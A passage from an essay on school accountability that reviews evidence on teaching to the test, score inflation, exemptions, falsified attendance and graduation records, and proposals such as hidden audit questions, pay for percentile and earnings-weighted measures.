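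The gain in earnings is, if anything, larger than expected from the gain in scores. Among New York pupils with better teachers, earnings rose by about 11 per cent for each extra SD of score. At that rate, a gain of 0.05 SD would raise earnings by about 0.6 per cent, while Deming and colleagues found a rise of 1 per cent. Their estimate is probably too imprecise to distinguish the two. Still, if the higher scores had come only from drill, earnings should not have risen.

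Pressure to earn the Recognized rating, by contrast, did not raise scores. Low-scoring pupils in schools close to that rating took less maths, completed less education and earned less at 25 than similar pupils at the same school in years when it was not close. Deming and colleagues call the harm large and report strong signs that these schools placed low-scoring pupils in special education, which exempted them from the test.

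The arithmetic of pass rates may partly explain why schools near the higher standard relied more on exemptions. Suppose a school needs a 40 per cent pass rate, and 35 of its 100 pupils would pass. It can teach five more pupils to pass or exempt 13 who would fail, since 35 out of 87 is just over 40 per cent. If a school needs 80 per cent and 78 of its 100 pupils would pass, it can teach two more to pass or exempt three who would fail. In general, if the required pass rate is t, one extra pass helps as much as 1/t exemptions, which is 2.5 exemptions at 40 per cent but only 1.25 at 80 per cent.

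The two kinds of school also had different reasons to improve. One risked an official evaluation and perhaps its leaders' jobs, while the other could earn praise and a small bonus. Districts sometimes sent management teams or provided extra tutoring to schools already rated Low-Performing. The study measures the combined effect of everything the pressure led to, so some of the benefit may have come from this help.

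Texas also shows that inflated scores and real benefits can occur together. The pass rate in eighth-grade maths rose from about 58 per cent among pupils who entered high school in 1994 to about 91 per cent among those who entered in 2000. One analysis found that the tests became easier between 1995 and 1998, and Klein and colleagues found that primary school pupils gained more on the state's tests than on the national assessment. Yet some pupils at high schools under pressure to improve went on to earn more.

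Every school in the study was already subject to the rating system, so comparing more pressure with less cannot show whether Texas pupils as a whole were better off than they would have been without ratings. If every school neglected music, for example, the loss would not appear in the results. The records also omit people who moved to other states, and 25 is early to judge the earnings of recent college graduates.

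Deming and colleagues cite two earlier studies, but neither examined whether the schools that raised scores were the ones whose pupils benefited. One compared earnings across states that had introduced accountability at different times and found inconsistent effects. The other found that systems requiring only minimum competence lowered the later college performance of high-achieving pupils, while more demanding systems improved performance in college maths.

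### No Child Left Behind and the Welsh league tables

Five American states had some form of school accountability in 1994, and 36 had it by 2000. The No Child Left Behind Act of 2002 extended it to every state. The act required yearly tests in reading and maths, published results for each group of pupils, and penalties for schools that missed their targets.

Thomas Dee and Brian Jacob estimated the effect of No Child Left Behind by comparing states that already had similar rules with states that did not, where the law changed much more. They used the National Assessment of Educational Progress as their audit test. By 2007 the law had raised fourth-grade maths scores by about 0.23 SD. Eighth-grade maths also improved, particularly among low-scoring pupils, but fourth-grade reading did not.

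Because the maths gains appeared on an audit test, much of the improvement was probably real learning. No one has a comparable estimate of the law's effect on these pupils' earnings. Across states, Doty and colleagues found that a 1 SD improvement in eighth-grade maths was associated with about 8 per cent higher earnings. If the fourth-grade gain of 0.23 SD had lasted until eighth grade, the predicted rise in earnings would be 0.23 × 8, or nearly 2 per cent. That forecast is probably too high, because early gains usually fade.

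Wales reduced the pressure on secondary schools in 2001 when it stopped publishing tables of their exam results, while England continued. Simon Burgess and colleagues compared pupils' progress in the two countries before and after the change. They found that Welsh pupils fell behind by a total of almost two GCSE grades each across all their subjects. The best quarter of schools were unaffected.

This study is weaker evidence about learning than Dee and Jacob's because it used GCSE results, which English schools still had a reason to improve. If English schools became better at choosing easy courses or preparing for exams, Welsh pupils would appear to fall behind even if they were learning as much as before. The study still shows that publishing results can change what schools do, even without any bonus or threat of closure.

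### Current rules and falling American scores

The Every Student Succeeds Act replaced No Child Left Behind in December 2015. It kept the yearly reading and maths tests in grades three to eight, and one round of tests in high school. States must still identify their weakest schools, including at least the lowest-performing 5 per cent of those that receive federal money for poor pupils, but they now decide what those schools have to do. Their school ratings must also include at least one measure other than test scores, graduation and progress in learning English, and many states use attendance.

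England still publishes schools' exam results but has changed its inspections. Ofsted, the school inspectorate, stopped giving state schools a single overall grade in September 2024 and introduced report cards, with separate grades for different aspects of a school, in November 2025. The main measure of secondary pupils' progress also could not be calculated for the 2025 and 2026 exams, because the primary school tests it uses as a starting point were cancelled during the pandemic.

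Some American analysts blame weaker accountability for the country's falling scores. The weakest eighth-graders' scores on the national assessment began to fall after about 2013, years before the pandemic, while the strongest pupils' scores held steady or rose. The federal government had begun to exempt states from parts of No Child Left Behind in 2012. The law had helped low scorers in maths the most, so the timing and the pupils affected both fit this explanation.

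Other evidence fits this explanation less well. Reading scores fell too, although Dee and Jacob found no sign that the law had raised them in fourth grade. Scores have also declined in many other rich countries, which did not change their rules at the same time. American adults' average literacy scores fell between 2017 and 2023, though most of them had left school long before the federal rules changed. Smartphones became common among teenagers in the same years, and many states had cut school spending after the 2008 recession.

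Weaker accountability could still have contributed to the decline without being its main cause. A better study would compare states that relaxed their rules with states that kept strict ones, using a test that carries no rewards or penalties in either group. It would have to account for the possibility that states relaxed their rules because their schools were already struggling.

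## Attempts to build measures that are harder to distort

*Learned helplessness about “teaching to the test”*, a 2025 post on the online forum LessWrong, argues that the test may be to blame if teachers can raise scores without teaching the subject. In its invented example, a school teaches the multiplication table up to 10 × 10, and the education department judges it by two questions that never change, 5 × 5 and 7 × 8. Teachers will drill those two answers and neglect the rest. If the department drew new questions at random each year, a class that knew only those two products would get about 2 per cent right on average, so teachers would do best to teach the whole table.

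Random questions would make the test easier in some years than in others, so the post sorts the products by difficulty and proposes a test with one trivial question, one easy, two medium and two hard. This makes the test slightly predictable again. Only 16 of the 100 products are hard, counting 7 × 8 and 8 × 7 separately, but they make up a third of the marks. Each hard product is about four times as likely to appear as each of the 33 easy ones, so a teacher short of time would start with the hard ones. This does little harm here, because hard products need more practice anyway.

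Multiplication is unusually simple to test because a computer can list every possible question. Commenters on the post asked how a written test could show whether pupils can make music, hold a conversation in Spanish or work in a team. One thought that, at least until AI could hold a conversation, testing such skills required a skilled examiner for each pupil, and that schools would reject the cost and the risk of inconsistent marking. Another pointed out that most tests have time limits, probably because rooms and supervisors cost money, although few people care how fast a pupil does algebra. People also disagree about what pupils should learn, so any test is a compromise.

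Better tests, even if imperfect, are often affordable. England's language GCSEs, for example, include a speaking test worth a quarter of the marks. In 2012 Matthew Chingos calculated that American states' main testing contracts cost about $27 a year for each pupil in grades three to nine, roughly a quarter of 1 per cent of school spending per pupil. Written answers cost more to mark. In 2003 the US Congress's audit office estimated that states would spend $1.9 billion on tests over seven years if they used only multiple-choice questions, and $5.3 billion if they all added some written answers. Even at three times the cost Chingos calculated, tests would take up less than 1 per cent of school spending.

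Money may not be the main obstacle to better tests. The post's author once organised a university entrance exam that ran for several days, and answers leaked from the early sessions to later candidates. The author made four new versions a day by shuffling a larger stock of questions, and printed answer strips that made marking quicker. The university dropped the system the next year. The author suspects that senior staff had been selling the answers. This is only a guess, but the people who choose a test may also gain from its weaknesses.

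### When to announce what a test will cover

Keeping exam questions secret encourages some pupils to learn more and others to give up. Lazear (2006), in *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test*, compares exams with speed traps. Drivers who know where the police are waiting slow down only there. If the locations are secret, drivers slow down everywhere when the expected fine is high enough, and don't slow down at all when it is too low.

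Suppose a subject consists of 100 facts, a test covers ten of them, and each right answer is worth 10 units to a pupil. If the questions are secret, each fact has a one-in-ten chance of coming up, so learning it is worth 1 unit on average. A quick pupil who needs 0.5 units of effort to learn a fact learns all 100, while a slow pupil who needs 3 units learns none. If the school announces the ten facts, learning each one is worth 10 units, and both pupils learn only those ten.

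Lazear therefore recommends announcing the exact requirements to pupils who find learning hard. In this example, keeping the questions secret produces more total learning as long as more than a tenth of the pupils are quick, but the slow pupils get nothing from it. A longer test would help both groups. With 40 secret questions, learning each fact is worth 4 units, so even the slow pupils learn all 100 facts.

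Announcing the questions may be the right choice for a struggling class, but the score is then no evidence about the other 90 facts. The same problem arises in Koretz's example of applicants who learn the 40 test words in advance.

### Hidden audit questions

Nonpartisan Education Review's *Teaching to the test* asks how responsible teachers could avoid teaching to a test that covers the official curriculum thoroughly. But Koretz (2005) argues in *Alignment, High Stakes, and the Inflation of Test Scores* that matching a test to the curriculum is not enough to prevent score inflation. A test can cover every topic and still use the same kind of question for each one every year.

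*Self-Monitoring Assessments for Educational Accountability Systems* (Koretz and Béguin, 2010) cites a guide to the Massachusetts tenth-grade test. The guide tells pupils to remember the ratios 3:4:5 and 5:12:13 because questions about Pythagoras' theorem usually have whole-number answers. A pupil can then find the third side of the usual triangles without understanding the theorem.

They define a skill's test weight as the change in the score when pupils get slightly better at that skill, or

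λ = ∂(score) / ∂(skill)

A test score misleads when the weights the test gives to skills differ from the skills' real importance and teachers notice. In one test, coordinate geometry had far more weight than the state's curriculum justified, because algebra questions often happened to use it. Teachers can exploit such a mismatch by moving time from underweighted topics to overweighted ones, or by coaching pupils in details that do not matter, such as how to eliminate wrong answers.

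Koretz and Béguin propose adding less predictable questions to the official test itself. For Pythagoras' theorem, pupils might get a calculator and a triangle whose third side is not a whole number. As with a separate audit test, a smaller gain on these questions than on the usual ones would suggest inflation. The advantage over a separate test is that pupils who can't tell the questions apart will try equally hard on both.

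Test makers reuse similar questions partly because doing so makes it easier to compare one year's results with the next. A less predictable test therefore measures progress less precisely. Keeping questions hidden also works only for a while, because teachers can add them to their drills once they have seen them.

New York State was a good place to try the idea because its eighth-grade maths scores had risen over three years by nearly seven times as much as its scores on the National Assessment of Educational Progress did over a similar period, and officials had publicly admitted that the results were misleading. In *Auditing for Score Inflation Using Self-Monitoring Assessments*, Koretz, Jennings and colleagues (2016) put hidden questions into the state's maths tests in three grades. In many of the trials, the gap between scores on the usual and hidden questions was larger in groups expected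 to have had more drilling, such as pupils who had just missed the pass mark the year before. Other trials found no such difference, but some forms of the test had room for only four hidden questions, so those trials may have been too small to detect one. The method is promising for judging a whole state, but these results would not justify accusing a single school of score inflation.

### Testing a sample of pupils

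A government that only wants to know how its pupils are doing can test a sample instead of every pupil. A random sample of 2,500 measures the national average to within about 0.04 standard deviations. Surveys usually pick whole schools, whose pupils resemble one another, so they need more pupils for the same precision, perhaps 15,000. At $27 each, testing 15,000 pupils costs about $400,000, compared with $16 million for a year group of 600,000. Different pupils can also answer different questions, so the survey can cover much more of the subject than one child could in an hour.

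Teachers have little reason to drill for a test given only to a sample of pupils, because it provides almost no information about their school. With 25 pupils from each school, the margin of error for a school's average is about 0.4 standard deviations, larger than most of the differences parents would want to know about. A country can therefore use a sample to track whether its pupils are improving, but not to identify which schools need help.

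Sample tests also have weaknesses. Koretz and Béguin note that the National Assessment covers only three grades, and not every year. Ho and Polikoff (2025), in *Test-Based Accountability in K–12 Education*, say its stakes are low but not zero. If a governor promises to raise the state's ranking on it, schools there may start preparing for it too.

### Paying by rank

A bonus for reaching a fixed score works only if the score means the same every year, which pushes test makers to repeat their questions. The economists Gadi Barlevy and Derek Neal proposed a scheme called pay for percentile to avoid this. It groups pupils from different schools who had similar earlier scores, ranks each group on a new test, and pays teachers according to how many others in the group their pupils beat. Only the ranking affects pay, so the test can change completely from year to year. Teachers of weak pupils are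 at no disadvantage, because those pupils compete with others who started at a similar level.

Suppose two such pupils have different teachers, and £500 goes to the teacher whose pupil scores higher. Luck makes the difference between their scores vary with an SD of 10 points. If both teachers work equally hard, teaching one pupil an extra point's worth of maths raises that pupil's chance of winning by about 4 percentage points, which earns the teacher £20 on average. If the extra maths is also worth £20 to the pupil, the teacher has exactly the right incentive. The general rule is

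prize = value of an extra point / increase in the chance of winning

The rule counts a point gained by drill the same as a point gained by learning, so the scheme still depends on an unpredictable test. It also does nothing for untested subjects. Because ranks are relative, they cannot show whether pupils as a whole have learned more. A ministry would need a separate test for that, ideally one without stakes.

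*Designing Effective Teacher Performance Pay Programs* (Mbiti, Romero and Schipper, 2023) compared pay for percentile with a simpler scheme, called Levels, in 180 Tanzanian primary schools. Each scheme ran in 60 randomly chosen schools, and the other 60 had no bonuses. Levels paid teachers for each skill a pupil mastered, from recognising numbers to multiplication, and paid more for skills that fewer pupils passed. The average bonus was about half a month's pay. The table gives the effects after two years.

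| Scheme | Test that counted | Test that did not count |
|---|---|---|
| Levels | +0.22 SD | +0.095 SD |
| Pay for percentile | +0.13 SD | +0.041 SD (not statistically clear) |

Less than half of each gain appeared on the test that did not count. The two tests had similar content, so Mbiti and colleagues attributed the difference to pupils trying harder on the one that counted. Neither scheme lowered scores in science, which earned no bonus. The Levels scheme did not leave the weakest pupils behind, probably because it had several thresholds and every pupil was close to one.

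The simpler scheme, levels, may have done better because it gave teachers a clear goal, though the difference in results could be due to chance. Teachers understood both schemes, but those under pay for percentile expected bonuses 18 per cent smaller. Levels is also easier to run, since it needs only one test a year and no record of each pupil's earlier results. A later, cheaper phase of the Tanzanian bonus programme also improved basic reading and numeracy (Schipper, Mbiti and Romero, 2022, *Designing Testing Scalable Teacher Incentive Programme Tanzania*).

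Results elsewhere vary. In a Chinese trial described in *Teaching to the Tails*, pay for percentile raised average scores, while bonuses based on final scores or on gains did not. Mbiti and colleagues report that pay for percentile also improved learning in Rwanda, but in Uganda it helped only the top pupils in schools with textbooks. They do not mention effects on adult earnings. Governments have shown little interest in these designs. Nonpartisan Education Review quotes Koretz's remark in 2020 that proposals such as hidden questions and Barlevy and Neal's scheme "have not affected practice".

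### Attendance, graduation and surveys

Better tests still miss most of teachers' effects on pupils' behaviour. The Fordham Institute argues that officials should use more kinds of evidence, including visits from independent inspectors, when more depends on the result. Attendance and suspensions look like useful additional measures, since teachers who improve them raise graduation rates more than teachers who raise test scores do. But that evidence comes mostly from schools that had little to gain by changing their records, and the staff who benefit from good attendance figures also record attendance.

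The No Child Left Behind Act required states to identify "persistently dangerous" schools. Education Next's *Education Reforms Should Obey Campbell's Law* says that reported violence then fell almost to zero in hundreds of districts, because many schools stopped reporting it. In 2017, the Washington Post found that at least seven of Washington, DC's 18 high schools had sent pupils home for misbehaving without recording a suspension. Some of these schools also marked the pupils present, which raised recorded attendance as well as lowering recorded suspensions.

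Schools in Washington, D.C., also inflated their graduation rates. In 2017 colleges accepted every member of Ballou High School's graduating class, but reporters from WAMU and NPR found that half of those graduates had missed more than three months of school that year. A review for the city found that about a third of all its public school graduates in 2017 had received diplomas against the rules, mainly because they had missed too many classes or had misused credit recovery courses. The graduation rate fell only from about 73 to 69 per cent the next year, so many of these pupils could probably have met the rules if their schools had enforced them.

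Surveys of qualities such as self-control and persistence can mislead even when everyone answers honestly. Pupils who rate how hard they work have to compare themselves with someone, usually their classmates, so a school that raises everyone's standards may get lower ratings. Martin West and colleagues found signs of this in Boston, where winning a place at a charter school raised pupils' maths scores but lowered their ratings of their own self-control and persistence. In a 2015 review of ways to measure such qualities, the psychologists Angela Duckworth and David Yeager concluded that these questionnaires were not ready for comparing schools. If schools were rewarded for high ratings, teachers could also coach pupils on which answers make the school look good, and could do so just as easily for questions about happiness.

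Using many measures limits the gain from falsifying any one of them, but it also gives a school more chances to find one that is easy to change. Some harms can occur even when the measures are accurate. Ho and Polikoff list segregation among the unintended effects of accountability, and better-off families may choose schools with high results however accurate those results are. Ho and Polikoff also point out that a low score cannot show whether a school lacks effort or support. A ministry may cite the score to justify tougher penalties, while the school cites it to ask for more money.

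### Weighting outcomes by predicted earnings

Anyone who combines several measures has to decide how much each one counts, and one way is to weight them by how well they predict later earnings. In *Welfare Added?*, Eastmond, Ricks and colleagues (2026) use several outcomes to decide which teachers should teach which pupils.

Suppose teacher A would raise each pupil's predicted lifetime earnings by £5,000 in a class of low scorers and £2,000 in a class of high scorers, while teacher B would raise them by £3,000 in either. If A teaches the low scorers and B the high scorers, the average gain is £4,000. If they swap classes, it is £2,500. A school can therefore raise its pupils' predicted earnings by changing which teacher takes which class, without replacing anyone.

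Eastmond and colleagues estimate that the best assignment of teachers would raise pupils' earnings by an average of $3,000 in present value. Low-achieving pupils would gain 66 to 142 per cent more than under simpler policies, such as replacing the worst teachers. Considering several outcomes rather than maths alone helps, but dividing pupils into many types does not, because there is less data on each type and the teacher who looks best for it is more likely to have just been lucky. The $3,000 estimate already allows for this luck.

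The estimate is a forecast that depends on surrogacy, the condition that students with equal results go on to have equal earnings. This condition is more plausible when schools use the results only to assign students to teachers than when they use them to set teachers' pay. Even then, a teacher who would rather not teach low scorers has a reason to get poor results with them.

If bonuses depended on the index, its weights would quickly become unreliable. Suppose that, in past data, each extra point in maths was associated with £100 more in lifetime earnings and each extra day at school with £50 more. Marking an absent pupil present on ten days would then add £500 to the pupil's predicted earnings, as much as five points in maths, without raising their actual earnings. The index also gives teachers no credit for making pupils happier unless happier pupils earn more.

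Paying teachers according to their pupils' actual adult earnings would remove the need for a forecast, but it would take far too long. A child who is ten in 2026 will be 28 in 2044, when many of today's teachers will have retired. At an interest rate of 5 per cent, a promise of £1,000 in 18 years is worth about £416 now. Judging teachers by their pupils' test scores a year later, as in the work on lasting value-added, shortens the wait but relies on test scores again.

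Waiting to see students' adult earnings would not reveal who the good teachers were either. In New York, a teacher one standard deviation better raised earnings at age 28 by 1.3 per cent. If the standard deviation of individual earnings is 80 per cent of the mean, the mean for a class of 25 will vary by chance with a standard deviation of 16 per cent. Even averaging over 20 such classes, a large part of a career, would leave a random error of 3.6 per cent, nearly three times the effect of the better teacher.

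Pupils' actual earnings are more useful for testing a reward scheme than for running one. A test could compare 20,000 pupils in schools that use the scheme with 20,000 in similar schools that do not. If the pupils' earnings are independent, the random error in the difference between the two groups' average earnings would be about 0.8 per cent. A ministry would have a good chance of detecting a gain of 2 per cent, but it would still have to wait until 2044.
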